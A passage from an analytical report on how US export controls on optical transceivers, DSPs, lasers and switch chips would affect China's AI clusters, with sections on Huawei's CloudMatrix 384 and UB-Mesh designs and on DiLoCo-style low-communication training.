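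Gigalight, a Chinese module maker, sells a compromise design with four DSP channels instead of the standard eight. Gigalight (2026) advertises a version that reaches 500 metres and uses under 12.5 watts, about 20% less power than a conventional design. If it works as advertised, the same supply of DSP channels could equip twice as many modules.

Another option is to replace each 800 Gb/s module with two 400 Gb/s modules. Each DSP is simpler, and the number of lanes and lasers stays the same if each lane still runs at 100 Gb/s, but the operator needs twice as many modules and switch ports. Going by the power figures in Gigalight's *2026 AI&DC 互连设计新希望* (2026), one end of a conventional short-range link draws about 10 watts at 400 Gb/s and 13 watts at 800 Gb/s, so two slower links would use about 55% more power than one fast one. Doubling the number of links would also bring the first failure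 in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs after about 13 minutes instead of 26, by Patel and Nishball's calculation. Lanes of 50 Gb/s would be easier to make but would also double the number of lasers.

Stockpiles could cover a supply gap of months, and perhaps longer. The 400,000 transceiver modules for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would cost $400 million at the $1,000 each that Huang quoted in 2025, and the DSPs alone would cost much less. Maintaining an existing cluster takes far fewer modules. If each of its 200,000 links failed once in five years and every failure used up one module, the operator would need 40,000 spares a year, a tenth of the number installed. The real number would be lower, since many faults can be fixed without a new part.

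Chinese module makers could also divert DSPs meant for exports to domestic buyers. They appear to sell about 2.6 times as much as China buys, so a three-month stock of DSPs at their normal rate of production could supply Chinese buyers for nearly eight months. But some of that stock would be in their factories in Thailand, and diverting it would break contracts with American customers. Stocks also become outdated quickly, since manufacturers took about four years to move from mass production of 400 Gb/s modules to 800 Gb/s, and less than three more to reach 1.6 Tb/s.

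### Lasers, modulators and detectors

China's position in lasers depends on the type of laser. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) combines the light source and modulator on one chip, which makes it fast but difficult to manufacture. In silicon photonics, the module maker builds the modulator into a silicon chip and adds a continuous-wave laser, which only has to shine steadily.

Foreign firms dominate the market for lasers used in modules of 400 Gb/s and faster. In 2025, American firms earned about 60% of revenue from sales to other companies, Japanese firms 31%, and the largest Chinese seller 4.3%. In continuous-wave lasers for silicon photonics, however, the same Chinese firm ranked second in the world with 23.6%, behind a Japanese company with 31.7%.

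Dagong International (2025), a Chinese credit rating agency, is more pessimistic. It says that Lumentum and Coherent have a monopoly on continuous-wave lasers and that Chinese firms meet less than 5% of high-end needs. The monopoly claim is hard to reconcile with the sales figures, in which a Japanese firm ranks first. The 5% figure may still be right for the most powerful lasers, because the 23.6% share covers all lasers of 50 milliwatts or more. That share also excludes lasers that companies make for their own modules.

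China's main weakness is in fast electro-absorption modulated lasers (EMLs). Dagong International reports that Chinese module makers still have to import EMLs that run at 50 Gb/s or more, but it also says the Chinese firm Yuanjie made 40 million 100 Gb/s EMLs in 2025. That number probably describes capacity or plans rather than actual output. The leading Chinese seller earned only about 600 million yuan from all its lasers that year, and virtually all of its revenue from high-speed products came from continuous-wave lasers rather than EMLs.

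Manufacturers can avoid the EML problem by using silicon photonics, which also needs fewer lasers. A 400 Gb/s module needs four EMLs or two continuous-wave lasers, and a 1.6 Tb/s module needs eight EMLs or four continuous-wave lasers. Crealights Technology reports that silicon photonics made up 40% of China's AI transceiver sales in 2025 and forecasts a 56% share by 2030. Foreign foundries such as Israel's Tower make some of the silicon chips for Innolight, but the chips don't need advanced transistors, and Chinese factories could learn to make them. Manufacturers can also build detectors into the chips, so detectors are unlikely to be a serious obstacle.

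A crystal called a Faraday rotator may cause more trouble. It is part of the isolator that most lasers need to stop reflected light from destabilising them. Dagong International counts eight isolators in an 800 Gb/s module and reports that Coherent and Japan's Granopt control 90% of the world's capacity to make the crystals. Coherent stopped selling them directly in 2025, which halved the supply and pushed up prices. Chinese makers are expanding, and Nvidia and Google have approved one of them, Dongtian Micro.

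If the US banned laser exports, Chinese companies could still buy lasers from Japan unless Japan banned them too. But they might not find many for sale, since lasers are already in short supply worldwide, according to Cignal AI.

### Switch chips and network cards

Three American companies now have switch chips that handle 102.4 Tb/s one-way: Nvidia (Spectrum-6), Broadcom (Tomahawk 6) and Cisco (G300). IEEE ComSoc's *Broadcom’s Open Ethernet Fabric* covers the Tomahawk 6. Cisco announced the G300 in February 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric*.

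Centec, a company in Suzhou, appears to make the fastest Chinese switch chip that is on general sale and has a well-documented capacity, which is 25.6 Tb/s. It began delivering the chip in small quantities in 2024, four to five years after Broadcom shipped one of the same capacity. BIS put Centec on the Entity List in 2023. Huawei and ZTE also design switch chips for their own equipment, and some of those may be faster.

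The main drawback of using slower chips is that a large cluster needs more of them. The comparison below assumes 32,768 accelerators, each with one 400 Gb/s connection, and a network that lets them all communicate at full speed.

| | Chip of 102.4 Tb/s | Chip of 25.6 Tb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ports of 400 Gb/s | 256 | 64 |
| Layers of switches | 2 | 3 |
| Switch chips needed | 384 | 2,560 |
| Transceivers per accelerator | 4 | 6 |

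An operator using the slower chip needs nearly seven times as many chips, and the larger network uses more power and has more parts that can fail. The operator could reduce the cost by giving the top layer of the network less capacity, as Meta did for Llama 3.

As with DSPs, manufacturing limits how quickly China can catch up. Broadcom used 7 nm for its 25.6 Tb/s chip, 5 nm for 51.2 Tb/s and 3 nm for 102.4 Tb/s. A designer limited to 7 nm could join several smaller chips in one package to exceed 25.6 Tb/s, but the result would be larger and hotter than Broadcom's.

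Sales of finished switches are a poor guide to who makes the chips inside them. IDC (2026) gives Huawei 5.8% of the world's Ethernet switch revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and the American company Arista 14.6%, but Arista buys its switch chips from other companies, mainly Broadcom. The Chinese company H3C advertises a 1.6 Tb/s switch for AI, as well as switches with co-packaged optics. These products show that H3C can build modern switches, but not that it can design the chips in them.

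China's need for switch chips is also growing, because its companies are building larger scale-up networks. In the Chinese broker's report *超节点系列报告一*, Chen and Li (2026) list systems from Huawei, Alibaba and Sugon and expect Ethernet to become the main way to connect their accelerators. Nvidia's systems show the same trend. In *交换芯片“配角变主角”*, Jiang (2026) estimates that the switch chips in a Rubin rack are worth 122% more than those in a GB300 rack.

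Network cards are less of a problem. Cards from independent Chinese suppliers are generally slower than the 800 Gb/s ones from Nvidia and Broadcom, but an accelerator designer can build the network connection into the accelerator, as Huawei does with its Ascend chips. Losing access to foreign cards would do more harm to Chinese companies that use Nvidia GPUs, because their software often relies on Nvidia's cards.

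### How new designs would move the choke point

If co-packaged optics spread, American control over DSPs would matter less, because co-packaged optics don't need them. Companies that make switch chips would gain influence, because buyers get the optics and the switch chip as one product. Nvidia and Broadcom would decide whose lasers and fibre connectors go into most switches. A Chinese company could build its own version around a Chinese switch chip, but it would need advanced packaging and lasers more powerful than those in today's modules.

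Near-packaged optics may suit China better. The optical parts sit on the circuit board 3 to 10 centimetres from the switch chip, close enough to work without a DSP. This design avoids the most difficult packaging and lets technicians replace the optical parts separately. Huawei has the most experience of using optics in scale-up networks, as in its CloudMatrix 384 system. Caixin Global's *Optical Interconnect Maker Lightelligence Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reports that Huawei had 98.4% of China's market for scale-up optical links in 2025. Lightelligence, the largest independent supplier, had 1.4%, so other Chinese accelerator makers have had little chance to use the technology.

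Optical circuit switches reduce the need for both switch chips and DSPs, but only in part of the network. An operator that used them to replace the top layer of a three-layer network would need no switch chips in that layer and no transceivers at that end of the links, so the cluster would use about five transceivers per accelerator instead of six. The remaining transceivers would still need DSPs or linear optics, as well as stronger light to make up for losses in the mirrors. Huawei already sells an optical circuit switch, and making the mirrors does not require an advanced chip process, so a US ban on these switches would do little unless China lacked the skill to run them. Running them requires software that plans connections in advance.

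### Which cut-offs would hurt longest?

The order and durations in this table are inferences based on the assumptions that allied governments join the ban, little is smuggled in, and Chinese operators want 400 to 800 Gb/s per accelerator. The last column gives the main reason for each estimate.

| Part | How long a cut-off would probably hurt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Switch chips | Five years or more, mostly as higher costs | The best American chips have four times the capacity of Centec's and use a process China lacks |
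| DSPs | Two to four years at 800 Gb/s, longer at 1.6 Tb/s | Leading Chinese module makers still buy American DSPs, but 7 nm is enough for 800 Gb/s |
| Fast EML lasers | One to three years | China imports them, but silicon photonics can replace many of them |
| Faraday rotators | One to two years | Two foreign firms have 90% of capacity, but Chinese makers are expanding |
| Network cards | About a year, and hardly at all for Huawei | Chinese cards are slower, but Ascend chips have built-in connections |
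| Continuous-wave lasers | Less than a year, except for the most powerful | A Chinese firm ranks second in the world |
| Modulators and detectors | Less than a year | Makers can build them into silicon chips without an advanced process |
| Optical circuit switches | Hardly at all | Huawei sells its own, and few clusters depend on them |
| Module assembly | Not at all | Chinese firms make far more than China buys |

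Losing foreign switch chips would cause the longest disruption, but losing foreign DSPs would probably do more damage in the first year or two. Operators can replace foreign switch chips with a larger number of slower Chinese ones if Centec and its rivals can make enough of them. Without foreign DSPs, Chinese companies other than Huawei would have to rely on stockpiles and linear modules until a domestic chip passed its tests and reached volume production.

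## What do Huawei's large clusters show?

Huawei designs its own accelerators, switch chips and optical links, so it is less exposed to a cut-off of network parts than any other Chinese company. It has also worked under US restrictions since 2019. Its large clusters are therefore the best available test of whether China can build fast networks under export controls, though they show less about companies that have to buy these parts.

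### How CloudMatrix 384 works

CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in a single scale-up network, which Huawei calls a supernode. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the layout. Of the machine's 16 racks, 12 hold a total of 48 servers with eight Ascend chips each, and the other four hold only switches. Huawei's own link, Unified Bus, connects everything, including 192 ordinary processors.

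The network has two layers of switches. Each server contains seven switch chips, each with 16 links to the second layer. The second layer has seven separate groups of 16 switch chips, one group for each switch chip in a server. Every second-layer chip has 48 ports, one for each server. Data sent between servers therefore passes through three switch chips: one in the sending server, one in the second layer and one in the receiving server. The links between the layers have as much capacity as the links inside the servers, so in principle every Ascend chip can send data to other servers at full speed at the same time.

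The layout adds up to 448 switch chips, more than one per accelerator, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack has 18 for 72 GPUs. In SemiAnalysis's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) count 6,912 linear optical transceivers of 400 Gb/s, or 18 per accelerator. Fourteen of the 18 serve the scale-up network, and the other four presumably serve the scale-out network. Linear transceivers have no DSP, so a US ban on DSPs would not have stopped Huawei from building the machine.

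Nvidia's rack uses copper for the same job. Huawei could not use copper because an Ascend 910C has only about a third of a Blackwell GPU's arithmetic speed. Matching one Nvidia rack takes more than 200 Ascend chips, which is too many to connect within copper's two-metre limit. Nvidia announced a similar optical system in 2022, which would have joined 256 Hopper GPUs, but never put it into production. Patel and colleagues blame its cost, its power consumption and the unreliability of so many transceivers. Nvidia could drop the design because a rack of its faster chips was powerful enough without optics.

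### How does it compare with Nvidia's rack?

The table compares one CloudMatrix 384 with one GB200 NVL72. None of the figures is an independent measurement.

| | CloudMatrix 384 relative to NVL72 | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in the scale-up group | 5.3 times (384 and 72) | Huawei and Nvidia |
| 16-bit arithmetic | "almost double", or 1.6 to 1.7 times | SemiAnalysis; the range is calculated |
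| Memory capacity | 3.6 times | SemiAnalysis |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 times | SemiAnalysis |
| Scale-up bandwidth per accelerator, one-way | 0.4 times (about 350 and 900 GB/s) | Calculated from SemiAnalysis's transceiver count; Nvidia |
| Scale-up bandwidth of the whole group | 2.1 times | Calculated from the row above |
| Power | 4.1 times | SemiAnalysis |

"Almost double" is generous, because SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's machine uses 4.1 times as much power in total and 2.5 times as much per operation, which implies only about 1.6 times as much computing power. The estimate of 300 PFLOP/s (300,000 TFLOP/s) for the whole machine looks sound, since Huawei's published efficiency figures imply about 750 TFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic per chip, or 289 PFLOP/s for 384 chips.

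The 350 GB/s figure assumes that half of the 14 scale-up transceivers per accelerator are at the servers and half at the second-layer switches. That gives each accelerator seven links of 400 Gb/s, which carry 2,800 Gb/s, or 350 GB/s, one-way. This is about two-fifths of a Blackwell GPU's NVLink speed, but the Ascend chip has only about a third of the Blackwell's arithmetic speed, so it takes less data to keep busy. The Ascend therefore has slightly more link speed for each unit of arithmetic than the Blackwell. The H800 that DeepSeek used had less than half as much as the Ascend.

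Measured speeds come fairly close to this. *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested transfers between individual dies, of which each 910C has two. A die could send 170 GB/s one-way to another chip in the same server and 150 GB/s to a chip in a different server. If both dies can do this at once, a chip can send 300 to 340 GB/s. Several of the paper's authors work for Huawei, so this isn't an outside test either, but its results are less flattering than the company's earlier account. Zuo and colleagues wrote that bandwidth falls by under 3% between servers, but here it fell by 12%. The delay rose by 1.4 microseconds, from 0.7 to 2.1, while Huawei had reported an increase of less than 1.

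### What has Huawei run on these machines?

The best evidence concerns running finished models. Zuo and colleagues used 256 chips of a CloudMatrix 384 to serve DeepSeek-R1, which has the same design as DeepSeek-V3. They used 96 chips to process users' prompts and 160 to generate answers. Each die in those 160 chips held one expert, an arrangement that only makes sense with fast links between servers.

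Each chip in the second group produced 1,943 tokens per second, with each user waiting just under 50 milliseconds per token. DeepSeek reported an average of 1,850 tokens per second for each H800 in everyday service, and 2,325 in a separate test. The Ascend was therefore roughly level with Nvidia's slowed-down chip. Huawei emphasises that the Ascend produced more tokens per unit of arithmetic speed, but this measure makes it look better than it is, because writing text depends heavily on memory speed, and the 910C's memory, at 3.2 TB/s, is nearly as fast as the H800's.

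Zuo and colleagues also timed the exchanges that send tokens to experts and collect the results. With 256 participants, CloudMatrix delivered tokens at 54 GB/s and collected results at 103 GB/s, compared with about 40 GB/s for both on H800s. The H800s used InfiniBand between servers, so the test compared a scale-up network with a scale-out one. An NVL72, which also has a scale-up network, would have been a tougher comparison.

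Another test isolates the network's value better because the chips stayed the same. Servers can save work by storing the intermediate results of earlier prompts and fetching them when a similar prompt arrives. Fetching these results over Unified Bus instead of the machine's ordinary data-centre network let the chips process prompts up to 1.52 times as fast.

Huawei also uses these machines commercially. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a service that runs DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and other Chinese models. One deployment of DeepSeek used all 768 dies. The system produced up to 2,400 tokens per second per chip, although exchanging data between experts still took at least a quarter of the time spent on the expert layers.

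There is less evidence about training. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes Huawei's best-documented large run, which used about 6,000 Ascend chips to train a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters. The run probably did not use CloudMatrix, since the engineers planned it with a simulation of the older Ascend 910B and kept tensor parallelism inside groups of eight chips. Utilisation reached 30.0%, up from 18.9% in an earlier setup with 4,000 chips. The improvement came from software changes that overlapped more communication with computation, moved most of the exchanges between experts inside the servers and cut the pipeline's idle time from 19% to 10.5%.

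The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second. DeepSeek's GPU hours imply that its 2,048 H800s processed about 3.2 million per second on a model with nearly the same number of active parameters. DeepSeek was therefore more than twice as fast with a third as many chips. DeepSeek's use of 8-bit numbers explains some of the difference, and the Ascend chips' slower speed and lower utilisation explain much of the rest.

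Huawei evidently had good links in CloudMatrix before it had software that made full use of them. Hu and colleagues timed training of a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 512 CloudMatrix dies. Overlapping communication with computation shortened each step by 26% with Huawei's standard software, and by 31% with a version that avoids unnecessary copying. Each die has 48 small cores for general calculations, but 24 of them had to move data instead for the network to reach 95% of its top speed. The team's new software hands that work to a separate copying engine, which made training steps up to 1.4 times faster.

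### UB-Mesh and the problem of failing links

A machine with thousands of transceivers has frequent faults. CloudMatrix 384 has about 3,456 optical links, assuming two transceivers per link. If each link failed once every five years on average, the rate Patel and Nishball assumed for Nvidia clusters, one machine would lose a link every 13 hours.

Huawei's next network design mostly avoids optics. In *UB-Mesh* (2025), Liao, Liu and colleagues propose racks of 64 accelerator chips, connected directly by cables instead of through switches. Each board holds eight chips, and each chip has a cable to every other chip on its board and to the chip in the same position on each of the other boards in the rack. Sixteen racks connect to one another in a similar pattern to make a pod of 1,024 chips, and switches join the pods into groups of up to about 8,000 chips. About 94% of the cables are copper.

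The design works because most training traffic stays local. In a two-trillion-parameter model that Huawei analysed, tensor parallelism and splitting long texts produced 97% of the traffic, which engineers can keep among nearby chips. In Huawei's simulations, the design trained models at within 7% of the speed of a network that connects all chips at full speed through switches, using 93% fewer optical modules and 98% fewer large switches.

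Fewer optical parts also mean fewer breakdowns. For about 8,000 chips, Liao and colleagues estimate that the switched design would have 633 network failures a year, 574 of them in optical links, while UB-Mesh would have 89. The average time between failures would rise from 13.8 hours to 98.5. These are company estimates rather than records from a working cluster.

UB-Mesh deals with the remaining failures in two ways. If a link breaks, the chips at either end directly notify the others that use it, instead of passing the message along step by step, and traffic takes another route. If an accelerator breaks, a spare in the same rack replaces it. Huawei's cloud service on CloudMatrix uses a different method, suited to running trained models. It constantly tests links and processes, and after a brief network fault it recalculates only the affected tokens, whereas earlier versions had to restart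 the whole cluster.

### Has the Atlas 950 shipped?

Huawei planned its next large system, the Atlas 950, for late 2026. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported in September that supernodes with Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were in commercial use. According to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026), customers in China have been able to rent Ascend 950 clusters since 30 September and customers abroad since 30 November. Huawei says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes.

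It is less clear how large the installed systems are. The Atlas 950 can have up to 8,192 accelerators, but the one Huawei displayed in Shanghai in July had 1,024. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (Tao, 2026) describes cabinets of 64 chips, with electrical links inside each cabinet and optical links between cabinets, much as in UB-Mesh. Optical circuit switches connect the cabinets, and a round trip between chips takes three microseconds.

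Tao gives the link speed only as terabyte-level. When Huawei announced the chip in September 2025, it promised 2 TB/s, probably counting both directions. That would be about two and a half times as fast as the 910C's links and slightly faster than the 1,800 GB/s of a Blackwell GPU. The sources for these figures contain no outside measurement of the speed, and the 910C's results suggest that the usable speed will be somewhat lower.

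Huawei's new chip has much faster links than the older 910C but no more raw 8-bit speed. The 1,024-chip machine performs 1 EFLOP/s (a million TFLOP/s) on 8-bit floating-point numbers, or about 1,000 TFLOP/s per chip, compared with about 4,500 for a Blackwell GPU. The 910C managed about 1,500 trillion operations per second, though on 8-bit whole numbers, which are less convenient for training.

The system after that will have 4,096 Ascend 960 chips and near-packaged optics. The first version of the chip is due in early 2027. Huawei says 5,500 of its optical units will replace 40,000 ordinary 800 Gb/s modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 14 watts for each module replaced, which is most of the power an ordinary module draws.

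### Can good networks make up for weak chips?

Huawei's strategy, according to Tao, is to use systems engineering to compensate, at least in part, for chips that China can't yet make as well as its rivals. CloudMatrix 384 suggests that this can work. Its chips are a generation behind, but the whole machine has more computing power, memory and total bandwidth than Nvidia's rack. The main drawback is that it uses more electricity, which Patel and colleagues argue China has plenty of. Larger groups also leave a smaller share of chips idle. In a Huawei simulation based on real customers' requests, groups of 384 chips kept over 94% in use, compared with under 91% for groups of 224.

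Customers are also buying the system. Tao reported more than 750 CloudMatrix 384 installations in the summer of 2026, and by September Huawei reported over 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes.

The case against starts with the clusters' total computing power. A thousand full-size supernodes contain 384,000 chips, with about as much arithmetic speed as 130,000 Blackwell GPUs. Huang's example of a single large cluster had 250,000 GPUs. Each CloudMatrix also uses more than five times as many accelerators as an NVL72, and each accelerator needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. For the same amount of arithmetic, Huawei uses about three times as many memory stacks as Nvidia. China is short of chips and memory rather than electricity, so Huawei's design uses more of what the country lacks.

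In April 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that most Ascend 910B and 910C chips contained dies from TSMC, which Huawei had obtained through another company, Sophgo, despite US sanctions. They estimated that TSMC had supplied 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C. Huawei had also stockpiled 13 million memory stacks, mostly from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. So the cluster that first proved China could build a large, fast system depended on foreign chips and memory, though the network was Huawei's own.

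Those estimates are more than a year and a half old. SMIC has been expanding, and Huawei has announced its own memory for the Ascend 950. If SMIC and Chinese memory makers can supply several million working chips a year, the shortage will ease and Huawei's networks will become more valuable, because it will have more chips to connect. Huawei's sales figures aren't enough to establish whether these suppliers can do that, because the figures don't show where the dies and memory came from.

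Better links can also raise the output of a given number of chips only up to a point, after which only more or faster chips help. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which communication took 30 to 45% of training time. Eliminating that time would make each chip 1.4 to 1.8 times as productive. A Blackwell GPU has about three times the arithmetic speed of a 910C, so even a perfect network would not close the gap per chip.

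Both views can therefore be right. Huawei's networks let it combine its chips into machines that compete with Nvidia's, and the supply of chips and memory determines how many it can build. That supply seems to constrain Huawei more than networking does.

### An earlier test with supercomputers

China faced a similar situation with Tianhe-2, which became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2013. It used Intel processors and a network designed by China's National University of Defense Technology. In 2015 the US government refused Intel permission to supply processors for an upgrade, and put the university and three supercomputing centres on the Entity List over suspected nuclear weapons work.

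A year later China unveiled a faster machine, Sunway TaihuLight, with 40,960 Chinese-designed processors. It ran the standard speed test at 93 petaflops, nearly three times Tianhe-2's 34, and led the world ranking for two years. Tianhe-2 was also upgraded, with Chinese accelerators replacing Intel's, but the upgrade took until about 2018.

This is weaker evidence that export controls backfire than people often claim, especially for networks. Chinese engineers had built their own supercomputer network by 2010, five years before the denial, so the denial can't have prompted them to learn how. TaihuLight's processors must also have been well under way by 2015. And its network was only partly Chinese, because Mellanox supplied the switch chips and network adapters, according to a 2016 report by the American computer scientist Jack Dongarra.

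TaihuLight also had a weakness similar to one that critics see in Huawei's clusters. On a second test, which depends more on moving data to and from memory, it reached only about 0.3% of its theoretical speed. Most supercomputers do badly on that test, but TaihuLight did worse than its main rivals because its memory was slow relative to its arithmetic speed.

The 2015 decision stopped one American company from selling finished processors to a few Chinese institutions. China could still import memory and chipmaking equipment, and its designers could still use foreign factories. Huawei has had to build its clusters with much less access to these imports and factories.

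## Can training methods make do with slow links?

Huawei makes up for weak chips with fast networks. Researchers, many of them at Google, have worked on the opposite problem, training a large model over a slow network. Their methods cut the traffic between groups of accelerators several hundredfold and train models of up to about ten billion parameters almost as well as ordinary training does. The methods don't reduce the traffic within each group, and the models get worse as the number of groups rises.

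### How DiLoCo works

In ordinary data parallelism, the replicas add up their gradients after every step. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023), lets groups of accelerators train for many steps without any contact:

1. Every group starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each group trains alone for *H* steps, often between 30 and 500. It uses AdamW, a standard optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters).
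3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference, known as the outer gradient, contains all the changes that the group has accumulated.
4. The groups average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimiser, the outer one, applies the average to the starting parameters. It has momentum, so it also repeats part of its earlier updates.
6. Every group takes the result as its new starting point.

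With *M* groups, starting parameters *θ* and group *m*'s parameters *θ*ₘ after *H* steps:

- average outer gradient Δ = (1/*M*) × the sum of (*θ* − *θ*ₘ) over all groups
- new *θ* = OuterOpt(*θ*, Δ)

The exchange in step 4 is as large as an ordinary gradient exchange but happens only once every *H* steps. This reduces traffic, but the groups' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes two copies descending parallel valleys, where a lower position means a better model. Their average may lie on the hill in between.

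In the first tests, training split across eight groups did as well as ordinary training while using 500 times less communication. But the early models were small, with at most 1.1 billion parameters.

### Spreading out and shrinking the exchange

The original DiLoCo sends the whole model at once, so the links are idle for many steps and then all the groups wait for the transfer to finish. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet. Its groups trained separately for about 38 minutes, then stopped for seven minutes to synchronise.

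In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made three changes. The groups exchange a few layers at a time instead of the whole model, which cuts the peak traffic of a 24-layer model eightfold. They keep training while the data is in transit and merge it when it arrives. In a 500-million-parameter model, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by less than 0.2%. They also send four bits per value instead of 16. Exchanging once in 100 steps with a quarter of the bits reduces total traffic 400-fold.

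In the simulation, Streaming DiLoCo let models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters spend 95% of the time computing with only 1 to 5 Gb/s between groups. Ordinary data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 Gb/s, respectively. Streaming DiLoCo needs little extra bandwidth for larger models because they also take longer to compute each step, which leaves more time to send the data.

Compression can go further than four bits. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes SparseLoCo, a method in which each group sends only the most important changes, in few bits, and adds whatever it left out to the next exchange. Rahman reports that this shrank the data 146-fold in a 72-billion-parameter run with negligible loss of quality.

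Simply rounding more coarsely doesn't work as well. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), rounding to four bits raised a 2-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.09%, but rounding to two bits raised it by 32%. Short experiments can also make compression look safer than it is. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training over long-distance fibre and found that a small language model tolerated one bit per value early in training, but a tiny network trained to completion needed five bits. At four bits, the tiny network's penalty grew from 1.8% after 40 exchanges to 86% after 640, because each site rounded its data differently from the central copy. The penalty disappeared once the central copy applied the same rounded update as the sites.

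### Training without waiting for every group

One late group can still hold up the whole run at an exchange. Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's version from April 2026, avoids this with a central synchroniser that runs on ordinary processors. The synchroniser collects a fragment of the model from each group that is ready, combines them, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends the result back. A group that breaks down can rejoin later.

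This would help an operator who has to mix good parts with poor ones. Google tested it on eight groups of TPU chips from two generations. The slowest group ran 18% behind the fastest before Google added a further 10% variation. The system did useful work 84% of the time when every exchange waited for all eight groups, and 100% of the time when it waited only briefly for stragglers, with similar benchmark scores.

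*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) also relaxes the exchange by letting groups mix their parameters approximately instead of matching them exactly. It reports much better use of the accelerators, with results comparable, and in some cases nearly identical, to DiLoCo's.

The table compares the main experiments with ordinary training. It includes the scaling study by Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*.

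| Experiment | Parameters | Groups | Communication between groups | Result against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming DiLoCo | 1 billion | 2 | 1 Gb/s, simulated | Same loss (2.45), in 8.75 hours instead of 1,097 |
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 2 | One exchange per 30 steps | Loss 0.1% lower |
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 8 | One exchange per 30 steps | Loss 1.1% higher |
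| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 8 | 0.84 Gb/s instead of 198 Gb/s, simulated | Text score 69.8 against 70.1, image score 58.8 against 58.7 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 9 billion | 8 | One fragment per step, whole model every 24 steps | Text score 68.0 against 67.8, image score 55.3 against 56.2 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 8, in four US regions | 2–5 Gb/s, real links | More than 20 times as fast |

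The last result is the most realistic test of slow links, since the data actually travelled between distant data centres. The run was also about as fast as one with all eight groups in the same place. But the factor of 20 overstates the method's advantage, because Google had not reserved extra bandwidth for the ordinary run. Google's own paper calls the test a "somewhat contrived comparison".

### How much quality does it cost?

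Charles and colleagues found that the penalty shrinks as models grow. With eight groups, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than ordinary training's at 35 million parameters but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two groups, DiLoCo did better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters, and tests at 4 and 10 billion confirmed the trend.

These comparisons slightly understate the penalty for splitting training into groups, because the outer optimiser is useful in itself. Using it with a single group, which saves no communication, beat ordinary training at every size. Compared with that single group, the penalty for eight groups at 2.4 billion parameters is 1.5%.

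Closing a 1% gap in loss can take a lot of computing. In the same experiments, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters took 3.4 times as much computing and reduced the loss by 5.4%. At that rate, making up a gap of 1.1% would take about a quarter more computing. Epoch AI has a higher estimate, that going from one group to eight takes 1.5 times the computing, probably in part because its baseline is a single group with the outer optimiser.

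If the computing needed keeps rising by half with every eightfold increase in groups, as Epoch AI's rough extrapolation assumes, training with 10,000 groups would take about six times as much computing as training with one. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also treats this loss of efficiency as the method's central limitation, and looks for better ways to combine the groups' work than plain averaging.

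### What would it save in a large run?

In the worked example of a 405-billion-parameter model on 16,384 accelerators, 128 replicas exchange gradients after every step, and each accelerator sends 12.6 GB per exchange. If the replicas exchanged once every 100 steps, each accelerator would send an average of 0.126 GB per step, or about 0.03 GB with four-bit values.

Exchanging less often saves very little time on a fast network. At 400 Gb/s one-way, the ordinary exchange takes 0.25 seconds of a 6.7-second step, and most of that can overlap with computation. At 1 Gb/s per accelerator, the ordinary exchange would take 101 seconds and lengthen the step to 107 seconds. With one exchange per 100 steps, the average step would take 7.4 seconds, and Streaming DiLoCo could hide most of the remaining delay. Spread evenly over the 100 steps, the traffic needs only 0.16 Gb/s per accelerator. That comes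 to 20 Gb/s for a whole replica of 128 accelerators, or 5 Gb/s with four-bit values.

But an operator would be unwise to let all 128 replicas train separately, because by Epoch AI's rule 128 groups would need about 2.6 times as much computing as one. Eight groups of 16 replicas would make more sense, with ordinary training inside each group of 2,048 accelerators and DiLoCo between groups. Each group would have to send the others about 18 Gb/s, or 4.4 Gb/s with four-bit values, a small fraction of the capacity of one 400 Gb/s port.

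Distance is not much of an obstacle either. A fibre carries many wavelengths of light, and Reddy estimates that one of them could carry 158 billion five-bit values per second over 1,000 kilometres, enough to send all 405 billion in under three seconds.

### Why each group still needs fast links

Every DiLoCo group must hold a complete model. Douillard and colleagues count 12 bytes per parameter for the parameters themselves and the inner optimiser's data. For 405 billion parameters that is 4.9 TB, which would fill the memory of 61 H100s without counting activations. DiLoCo adds two more values per parameter for the outer optimiser, though most of these can stay in the servers' ordinary memory.

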